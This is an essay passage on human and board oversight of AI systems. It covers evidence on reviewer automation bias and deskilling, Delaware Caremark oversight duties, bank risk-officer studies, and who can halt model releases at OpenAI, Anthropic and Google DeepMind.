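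Extra information on the screen can also persuade reviewers without helping them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that assessed both photographs and written specifications. Some participants saw whether the two assessments agreed. They followed the AI more when the assessments agreed, although the experimenters had made it equally accurate either way. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. A lender that adds a second score to the underwriter's screen should test whether underwriters catch more mistakes with it or just feel more confident.

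Reviewing the work of AI agents is harder, because there is more of it and a mistake may be buried in code. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three experiments in which a person working with a team of agents found 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. The agents caught many of the rest. They searched code and logs, while the person often noticed problems that called for scientific judgment, especially by looking at plots of the results. This division of labour is probably a better use of a person's time than having them read the same logs, which agents can do faster.

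Some reported rates of harm understate how often bad AI advice misleads reviewers. In a trial with pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that the AI made them more accurate overall, and that accuracy fell after they saw its output in only 0.6% of observations. But the 0.6% is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right and could hardly have misled anyone. A company that wants to know how well its reviewers resist bad advice should divide the number of times they were misled by the number of times they received such advice.

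### Green's critique of human oversight

Laws and policies often allow a risky system on condition that a person has the final say. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such documents from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require human discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight, usually without defining it. Green argues that most research shows people cannot do what any of these policies require.

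If human reviewers can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors, policies that require human review may do more harm than good. A government can adopt an algorithm that people have good reason to distrust and answer their objections by promising human review. People then stop arguing over whether to use the algorithm, even though the reviewers miss its errors. Green calls the result a false sense of security.

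In *State v. Loomis* (2016), one of Green's examples, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is pointless if it is only allowed to confirm what a judge has already decided, because it can improve sentences only by changing some of them. Telling judges that the score is useful but unreliable does not help them decide when to ignore it.

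Green also argues that frequent overrides do not prove that oversight is working. People may only be adding mistakes of their own, as most of the bail judges did. If a model does need constant correction, the company should improve it or stop using it.

Green's argument against relying on a human signature as the main safeguard is strong, but it needs qualifying. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment of a particular decision, which is close to Laux's first-degree oversight. The term doesn't cover a committee that studies a year's results and withdraws a bad model. Green wants more oversight by institutions, in which an agency would have to publish evidence that both the algorithm and the planned human review work, and get public approval before using either.

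The evidence that people cannot oversee algorithms is also less uniform than the critique suggests. Green acknowledges a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues cite other successes, along with a method that narrows the person's job. The system offers a short list that very probably contains the right answer, and a person chooses only when the list has more than one option. This made joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks. Some overseers are also skilled, such as the one in ten bail judges who beat the algorithm, but giving every judge the same discretion makes poor use of them.

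Average accuracy can also understate a reviewer's value, because it counts every mistake equally. In the court experiment, students with the assistant were barely more accurate than students without it at checking whether a creditor had asked for too much money, but they caught 94% of the faulty claims, compared with 61% for students without it. A company may reasonably accept more false alarms if its reviewers catch the mistakes that do the most damage.

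Overall, the evidence supports giving reviewers a say where they have information the system lacks, or can check its output against an independent source. They should also have shown that they catch errors in that kind of case. Green's demand for evidence before use would suit companies as well as governments. The lender should find out what share of wrong rejections its underwriters notice before it tells its board that they check every rejection.

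### Does accountability improve review?

Making reviewers answer for their decisions might help if they defer to a machine because deferring is easy. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this with a simulated flight task and an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants who expected to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission than those who did not.

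How well reviewers catch errors depends greatly on what they must answer for. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed the research and distinguished accountability for how a decision is made from accountability for its outcome. People think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain how they reached a decision to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. People who answer only for outcomes may become defensive and stick with a bad choice.

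In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before standing for re-election, bail judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. The judges went back to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The extra scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions.

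A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. The economist Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that judges face milder consequences for a mistake when they followed the algorithm's recommendation.

If a lender investigates only the bad loans that underwriters approved against the model's advice, underwriters are safest agreeing with the model every time. The lender should therefore also ask them to explain some of the decisions in which they agreed with the model, and should choose these cases before anyone knows whether the borrower repaid.

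### Loss of skill

Even a conscientious reviewer may get worse at the job. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, the operator gets less practice but must still step in when the machine fails, which tends to be when the work is hardest. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect and that overseeing them gradually makes people worse at it.

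Colonoscopy offers some of the most direct evidence. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths that can become cancerous. Before the AI was introduced, doctors there found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so the mix of patients, the number of procedures each doctor performed or something else may also have changed.

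New staff may never acquire the skill at all. The lender's current underwriters learned by assessing loans from scratch, but somebody who joins today may see only a score and a short list of doubtful files. In ten years the lender could have reviewers who have spent a decade agreeing with the software without learning to assess a loan themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and reserving work that keeps their skills up. The lender could have each underwriter assess a few files a week before seeing the score. This would take some time, but it would keep them in practice and produce independent judgments to compare with the model's. The doctors in the dermatology experiment caught the AI's mistakes only when they had first reached the right answer themselves.

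### Blame for the reviewer

When a reviewed system fails, the reviewer is the easiest person to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if they had very little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

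Green sees the same danger in oversight policies, which move accountability from the leaders who choose a system to the frontline staff who use it. Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses hundreds of self-employed applicants and an underwriter has signed off on each refusal. The company can say that a person made every decision, even though the underwriter did not choose the training data, could not see the pattern from individual files, and had a few minutes for each one.

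Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who has the power, knowledge and self-control needed for effective oversight is also morally responsible. Someone who lacks one of these through no fault of their own is a poor safeguard, and it is unfair to blame them. The advisers in Poland's employment service, whose managers discouraged overrides, had too little real power to oversee the system effectively or to be fairly blamed.

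Some reviewers are careless, and a company should be able to discipline an underwriter who approves files without opening them. But the company usually decides how many files each reviewer gets and what appears on the screen. A head of lending who allows four and a half minutes for a review that takes fifteen should answer for the errors a careful underwriter would miss in that time.

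## What boards must do and what they can see

The head of lending answers to the chief executive, who answers to the board of directors. The directors are the last people inside the company who can ask why underwriters get four and a half minutes for a review that takes fifteen. But they meet only a few times a year, and most of what they know about the lender's AI comes from the executives responsible for it.

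### The board's job

The board chooses the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. These decisions probably affect the use of AI more than any AI policy does, even though the board does not run the scoring model or review loans itself. If the chief executive's bonus depends only on loan growth, the head of lending will soon have the same target. The board should also approve the appointment, pay and dismissal of the chief risk officer. Otherwise the chief executive can remove a risk officer whose veto blocks their plans.

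The board also decides how much risk the company may take. For the lender's model, the board could require that no more than 3% of sampled decisions are wrong, and no more than 5% for any large group of applicants. Directors can tell when managers have broken a numerical limit like that, but not when they have broken a promise to "use AI responsibly".

The board receives regular reports on these limits, and it keeps some decisions for itself. At the lender, managers could need its approval to:

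- let a model reject applicants without a person's involvement;
- use AI for a new kind of decision about customers;
- raise a limit that the board has set;
- keep using a model that has broken the same limit twice in a year.

The list has to be short, or directors will start approving things without reading the papers.

### Full board or committee

Most boards delegate detailed work to committees of a few directors. A board can oversee AI itself, assign the job to an existing committee or create a new one.

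| Who oversees AI | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | Can dismiss the chief executive, and every director hears the same report | May have half an hour for AI at a meeting |
| Audit committee | Hears directly from the internal auditors | Chooses members for their financial expertise, and has a full agenda |
| Risk committee | Can weigh AI against the company's other risks | May treat a model's faults as a small part of credit risk |
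| AI or safety committee | Has time to question the engineers | Other directors may stop asking about AI |

Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* against giving all oversight to the audit committee, because many companies' greatest risks of harming people have nothing to do with their accounts. He recommends a committee specific to the company's industry, which would monitor legal compliance and the protection of customers and workers in the company's lines of business.

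That suits a company that sells AI. A lender probably needs only a risk committee with one or two members who understand models, since its model can do harm mostly through lending. In either case the full board should still discuss AI, because a committee can usually only recommend replacing the chief executive. Boards are also assigning AI to particular directors and recruiting directors with AI expertise, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

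### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware courts largely determine what their directors must do. The main case is *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health care company, paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent them. Chancellor William Allen approved a small settlement because the claim was weak, but wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system.

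Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and described two ways to breach it. Directors breach it if they completely fail to set up any system of reports or controls. They also breach it if they set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring a "red flag" (a clear warning that the company is breaking the law or heading for disaster).

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first kind of claim easier to bring. Three people died after eating ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries that contained listeria. Ice cream was the company's only product, yet the board had no committee on food safety, set no regular time to discuss it, and did not require managers to report on it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers had kept the board informed about operations in general. Strine's opinion for the court let the case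 go ahead because the directors had apparently made no effort of their own to monitor the company's most important safety risk.

In January 2023, a ruling about McDonald's extended the duty to officers, the senior executives below the board. Shareholders accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. The court held that officers must watch for red flags in their own areas and either deal with them or report them upward. At a Delaware lender, the head of lending could therefore be personally liable for deliberately ignoring evidence that the model discriminates. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the problem.

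### Why most claims fail

Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", as *Duty of Oversight* (2026) recalls. The directors' duty is to the company, so the shareholders sue on its behalf and any damages go to the company. They normally have to ask the board to bring the case first. To skip that step, they must show that at least half of the directors could not judge the request fairly, usually because those directors would probably be liable themselves. That means giving specific facts which suggest that:

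1. the directors had no reporting system, or knew of a red flag and did nothing;
2. the red flag pointed to lawbreaking or serious harm to the company, and was closely related to the harm that followed;
3. the directors knew that they were failing in their duty.

Even gross negligence is not enough to hold directors liable for failed oversight. Shareholders also have to make their case before they can demand evidence from the other side. In a suit against Boeing's directors, the judge ruled that the shareholders had to rely on company records obtained under Delaware's shareholder inspection law, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025).

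The Boeing case shows how much a board can know without being liable. In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. A first group of shareholders sued, and the directors settled for $237.5 million and a set of reforms. Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety, agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the board discussed safety at every meeting.

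In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Workers had taken out four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back. Nobody had recorded the removal or inspected the work. Shareholders sued again, with 95 pages of allegations based on reports to the board that the shareholders considered red flags.

On 13 August 2026 the judge, Morgan Zurn, dismissed the case. Many of the reports concerned business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, which directors may handle as they think best. Others concerned problems that played no part in the accident. The board knew that regulators had sent Boeing violation notices, but the shareholders did not show that it knew what the notices were about. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, repeated the defendants' argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is,"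 and worried that the shareholders were using thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

One set of reports is stronger evidence of how well the oversight worked. Boeing's employees sometimes certified a manufacturing step as complete when it was not. Managers repeatedly told the board's committees about this and described new training and better tools, but the 2023 report said the rate had held steady since 2021 and the managers' efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn saw managers working on a known problem, which is a good answer to a charge of bad faith. But a director who wanted to prevent accidents should have asked what managers would do differently after three years without progress.

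Oversight claims can survive a motion to dismiss when company leaders respond poorly to clear warnings. In September 2025, a Delaware court refused to dismiss claims against directors and officers of the drug maker Teligent (Jenner & Block, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, 2026). *Oversight Failures on Workplace Misconduct Can Support Fiduciary Duty Claims* (Berchem and Lian, 2026) describes a similar result at eXp World Holdings, whose leaders allegedly failed to respond to signs of sexual misconduct.

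Very few cases reach trial. Shiman (2026), in *How Caremark Has Become Oversized*, says that perhaps the first such trial of a public company's director began in July 2025, over an $8 billion claim by Meta's shareholders. The two sides settled the next day.

### Claims about AI

Shareholders have begun to bring oversight claims about AI, mostly over the material that companies used to train their models. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' liability, describes a suit accusing Adobe's board of knowingly letting the company train its AI tools on other people's copyrighted work. In July the blog reported a similar suit against Microsoft's board. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a suit alleging that Alphabet's directors ignored red flags about unlawful training on creative works, images and voiceprints. A suit over CoreWeave, which rents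 out computing power for AI, instead alleges failures of oversight, internal controls and disclosure, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

An oversight claim is much stronger if the company broke a law, so copyright is a natural place to start. But the copyright violations are only alleged. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, May 2026) reported that no Delaware court had yet ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk. In June, Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported that there was still no final decision.

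The older cases give a fair idea of how a court would approach a case about AI oversight. The law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that AI does not change the standard. Directors need not understand how a model works, but they must make a real effort to learn what it does for the company, have someone test it, and review whether they can still rely on it. They can delegate this work to experts, but they must keep asking about it.

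A company whose main product is an AI model would be in much the same position as Blue Bell. If its board received no regular reports on whether the model complied with safety laws, shareholders would have a strong claim after a disaster. The lender's board would be at similar risk if it never asked whether the scoring model complied with laws against discrimination. Monitoring by managers would not be a complete defence. The law firm Akin Gump warns in *Does AI Care About Caremark?* that piecemeal oversight at the operating level is not enough and that boards need a view of AI risk across the whole company.

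A board's duty of oversight is much weaker where no law applies. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, compares AI with cybersecurity at SolarWinds, a company whose software hackers used to reach thousands of its customers. Shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity once in more than two years. The court accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business but dismissed the claim, treating the threat of other people's crimes as mainly a business risk. An AI company's board might therefore escape liability for a danger that is widely discussed in the industry if no legislature has addressed it.

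### Harm to people outside the company

The duty of oversight protects outsiders only indirectly. If the lender's model wrongly refuses loans to thousands of people without breaking the law or costing the company much, the company's shareholders have little to sue over.

Strine thinks history gives us good reason to worry about this. Companies profited from tobacco, asbestos, leaded petrol and opioids, which harmed a great many people. Shareholders are supposed to get what is left after a company has paid everyone it owes, but companies pay out profits for years before the harm becomes clear, and shareholders don't have to give the money back. He expects competition to put AI companies under the same pressure, and concludes that they need strong outside regulation. At first, he would make companies that use AI liable for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove carelessness.

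Strine chose examples of products that turned out badly, so we cannot use them to estimate how likely AI is to turn out badly. They show that boards answerable to shareholders can approve very harmful products for decades. His remedy also helps the people inside the company who want to be careful. If the lender had to compensate every applicant it wrongly refused, the chief risk officer could argue that better testing would save money.

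### A stricter duty in Australia

Australian directors can breach their duty through ordinary carelessness, and a regulator can take them to court for it. In 2007 the directors of Centro, a shopping centre group, approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year. The finance staff and the outside auditors had also missed the mistake. In 2011 a federal court ruled that the directors had broken the law, because each should have read the accounts carefully and noticed the error. The directors complained about the volume of board papers, but the judge replied that a board can control how much information it receives.

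A Delaware court would probably not have held Centro's directors liable, because they had a reporting system and did not deliberately ignore a warning. The Australian standard gives directors a stronger reason to question a report they don't understand, but the consequences of breaching it can be mild. The court did not fine or ban any of Centro's non-executive directors. The standard would also be harder to apply to AI, because a director can be expected to know what a short-term debt is, but few could find an error in a model's test results.

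### What directors can see

Diligent directors can still miss a problem because of how managers present it. Suppose the lender's managers report that 2% of the model's decisions are wrong, which is within the board's limit of 3%. If self-employed people make up a tenth of applicants, the model could be wrong about 11% of them and 1% of everyone else, and the overall error rate would still be 2%. The managers would not have lied, but the board would learn of the problem only if it asked for separate figures for the two groups.

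Directors often don't ask about things they don't understand because they don't want to look ignorant. Strine notes that newer directors may assume that the experienced ones understand a complicated subject, while the experienced ones don't want to admit their confusion. Enron tried to protect itself against a fall in its own share price through separate entities funded with its own shares. If the price fell, the entities would lose the money they needed to pay Enron. The directors were mostly respectable people and could have spotted the flaw by asking someone to explain, step by step, what would happen if the price fell.

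Strine suggests that a bank's directors should watch its AI system at work, as both a loan officer and a customer would see it. The lender's directors could spend an hour on ten rejected applications that the auditors picked at random. The directors would learn what underwriters see and how little time they have, though ten files are too few to measure an error rate.

AI may also determine which problems reach the board. Companies use it to look for fraud, monitor compliance and filter employees' complaints. If the software misses a problem, no warning appears, and Matera points out that directors cannot consciously ignore a warning they never received. He argues that they can still be at fault if they ignore signs that the monitoring has failed. Such signs may include a sudden drop in alerts, or a clean report from the software while customers and regulators are complaining. Bongiorno and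 colleagues add that it may be hard to find out afterwards why the system behaved as it did.

Delaware law therefore gives directors a good reason to set up a reporting system, but less reason to find out whether its reports are vague. The Boeing directors benefited because nobody could show they knew what the regulators' notices were about, although a board that wanted to know would have asked to see the notices.

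The board's approval can also remain formally valid after a system's role has changed. Erpenbach therefore wants board reports to identify the decisions a system currently influences, not just its supplier and technical features. The lender's managers could report the share of scores that underwriters override and the share of applications that no person examines.

### Whether stronger oversight reduces risk

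Banks provide the best evidence, because they have had risk officers for longer than most companies and their losses are easy to measure. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) uses an index to measure how strong and independent risk management was at the 74 largest listed bank holding companies in America. The index includes whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

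Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher share returns and less tail risk (the risk of rare but very large losses) during it. The published version of the study found that, from 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year had less tail risk and higher returns on assets the next, other things being equal.

A cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and make safer loans, so the officer may not be the reason the loans are safer. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by comparing each bank with itself over time and by allowing for the effect of past risk on present controls. They still found the link, but a bank can also become more cautious for reasons these methods do not capture, such as a new chief executive.

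The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the crisis, allowed a better test because it forced some banks to add risk oversight. It required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) found no evidence that adding either one changed how much risk the banks took.

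Both results could be right. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing risk officers had, while the law only required banks to have them. A bank that appoints a risk officer because it has to can give that person low pay and little influence. If this explanation is correct, a bank gains little from appointing a chief risk officer unless it also gives that person power over the head of lending.

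The evidence on independent directors is similar. *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 2002) found that struggling American companies tended to add independent directors, but there was no evidence that this helped. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) studied new rules that forced some companies to appoint more of them. Performance improved when outsiders could easily learn about the company and got worse when they could not. The study measured how easily outsiders could learn about a company partly by how many financial analysts followed it and how accurate their forecasts were.

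Neither study looked at AI, and financial performance is not the same as safety. But a company that depends on complex models is likely to be hard for an outsider to understand, so it should not expect much from its directors' independence alone. Strine believes American boards have put too much weight on independence and too little on knowledge of the industry. At 65% of S&P 500 companies, the chief executive is the only director who is not independent. A lender could keep a majority of independent directors and still recruit one who has run a credit model at a company that isn't a competitor.

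### What disclosure counts measure

Companies now write about AI much more often in their public filings. Nearly 75% of S&P 500 companies name it as a material risk, according to Latham & Watkins, but that figure does not show whether their boards act on it. The accounting firm EY found that 48% of Fortune 100 companies cited AI in their filings as part of the board's oversight of risk in 2025, up from 16% a year earlier, and that 40% had assigned it to at least one committee. *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era* covers a wider range of companies and reports that only 27% of boards have written AI into a committee's formal duties.

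Some of this growth probably reflects better oversight, but companies also have other reasons to write about it. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, may recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI causes serious harm. After the Boeing ruling, Boeing's own lawyers, Nelles, Traps and colleagues, pointed out in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that detailed board records help defend against claims of poor oversight.

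Investors would learn more from how often a board rejected or changed a proposal to use AI, and how long managers took to fix the faults that auditors found, than from a count of committees and meetings. Boeing would have done very well on such a count for safety in 2023, with its expert committee and frequent meetings.

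## Who can stop a release at the leading AI companies

Companies that build the most capable AI models have set up their own safety committees, and many have published a frontier safety framework. The framework describes how the company will assess and limit severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. These frameworks mostly concern releases. A release is also the easiest decision to trace, because somebody has to approve it by a certain date, and a company that holds a model back may lose customers to a rival.

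### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI has had two parts since it restructured in October 2025. The company that builds and sells its models is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public mission. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. A decision to release a model has four stages:

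1. Staff test the model and compare the results with thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, which draws its members from across the company, assesses the risks and recommends safeguards.
3. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone Altman designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
4. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board, can require changes or halt the release.

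The person who decides on a release is therefore also responsible for OpenAI's growth. That is defensible for the same reason that the head of lending should answer for a lender's model, but it makes the committee's power to overrule the chief executive essential.

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general as part of its restructuring. The memorandum lets the committee halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Without that clause, the committee could object only that managers had broken the rules, not that the rules were too lax.

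Not For Private Gain (2026), an audit by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, checks the memorandum's other conditions one by one. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The company must also give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, at no charge. But OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval rights, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell how much power the committee has.

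One of the groups behind the audit is suing OpenAI, so the audit's judgments deserve some caution. But its facts come largely from court testimony and OpenAI's own publications.

### How independent the committee is

In September 2026, every director of the OpenAI Foundation except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, also sat on OpenAI's company board. The committee's other members were therefore also directors of the company that would lose revenue if they halted a release. Speaking of these directors, Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

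The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only on the foundation's board. Two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July 2026, but they sit on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. In September the foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board, and he attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. His appointment appears to meet the requirement, though the two boards still overlap heavily.

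The committee may be limited more by a lack of information than by a lack of power. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. If the foundation has none, the committee depends on the company's employees to tell it what is wrong with the company's models. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization", even though the foundation has the power to halt a release.

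The committee has nevertheless used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had delayed other models by asking for more information before its final review. He said there had been no pushback. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's power than a clause in a memorandum, but it does not establish which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether OpenAI made them safer in the meantime.

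### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two frameworks that differ in legal force. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, contains the chain of decisions described above. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The newer document rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless new safeguards reduce that risk enough. It refers readers to the older document for details of who makes the decision.

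When OpenAI (2026) published the new document, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. But OpenAI has named the new document as its framework under a California law that allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. Promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework therefore seem to carry less legal weight. According to Not For Private Gain, these include a promise to stop developing a model that reaches a "critical" level of capability. The Preparedness Framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new document covers internal use only in some cases.

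The committee's role in changing the rules is also limited. OpenAI must present material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework to the committee "for oversight", which may not include a right to reject them. The company's lawyers manage the process, and OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. If managers settle on a weaker threshold before the committee learns of it, the committee will find it harder to resist the change.

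The Preparedness Framework is also out of date. It predates the restructuring, so it does not mention that the committee now belongs to the foundation. It also left the safeguards for models with critical capabilities to a later update, which OpenAI was supposed to make before it had such a model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

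OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it had not published the update when it classified Astra as critical. It did add safeguards such as isolated test environments and extra monitoring. Choosing safeguards at that stage is a problem because the company already has a valuable model waiting, and every extra requirement delays its release.

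### Anthropic

Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether the safeguards on a model were sufficient. They generally had to share that decision with the board before going ahead. The officer also had to tell the board about serious breaches of the policy. Anthropic revises the policy regularly, so some of these details may have changed.

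The officer's job resembles that of a chief risk officer who must agree before a lender restarts its model. However, Jared Kaplan, who took the role in 2024, is also a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. A co-founder in that role understands the models far better than most risk officers could, but also helped build them and has a large stake in their success.

A board of seven directors oversees Anthropic's managers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of the directors. Shareholders elect the other three. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, and its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so they control those three seats.

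Anthropic's trust has no direct power over a release. If it believed that the company was about to release a dangerous model, it would have to persuade the four directors it appoints, or replace them. Those four could then outvote the other three and instruct the chief executive to wait, or dismiss a chief executive who refused. This could work if the four directors already shared the trust's concerns, but it would be a slow way to stop a release planned for the following week.

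It is also unclear whether the board has to approve a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who discussed Anthropic's share prospectus with Stokel-Walker, had not seen any explicit rule that such decisions must go to the board. Frazier described the choice of trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, who may therefore care about the mission or be reluctant to oppose the founders.

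### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and no foundation or trust sits above it. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the plan for dealing with a model that reaches a warning threshold. These councils can draw on knowledge from across Google, but their members work for the business that wants to release the model. Alphabet's board could overrule them, and the company's two founders have long held just over half of the shareholder votes.

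| Company | Who approves a release | Who could overrule them | Who chooses the people who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board, most of whose members are also company directors |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | The company's board, through its authority over the chief executive | The trust for four seats, and shareholders for three |
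| Google DeepMind | Managers, after internal councils approve the safety plan | Alphabet's board | Alphabet's shareholders |

Of the three companies, only OpenAI has a publicly known body outside management with explicit authority to halt a particular release. Anthropic's trustees are more financially independent of their company than most of OpenAI's committee members, but they have less direct say over releases. An ideal body would have the committee's power and the trustees' lack of financial interest, and none of the three companies clearly has one.

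### How 12 companies' frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared the frameworks of 12 AI companies with risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, grouped under risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. For each of the 780 scores, they gave reasons, supporting quotations and advice on how to improve.

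The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. On risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, the median was 20%. A company that adopted the best governance practices found among the 12 would have scored 75%. The gap between these two scores was wider than for any other group of criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some methods of analysing AI risks don't exist yet.

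The scores for independent checks were especially low:

- **Executive risk officer.** The median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail.
- **Internal audit.** Seven of the 12 companies scored 0%.

The frameworks also often leave the most important decisions open. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Several frameworks measure a model's risk against that of models competitors have already released. If one company lowers its standards, an equally dangerous model from another company appears to add little risk, so all of them can become less careful without breaking any promise.

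These grades are for documents, so they may miss an excellent audit team that a company's framework does not mention, or credit an impressive process that nobody follows. Stelling and colleagues, who acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Anthropic's 75%, for example, does not show whether a co-founder can be an independent risk officer. A higher score would not necessarily mean less risk either. When the law forced American banks to appoint chief risk officers, researchers found no evidence that the banks changed how much risk they took.

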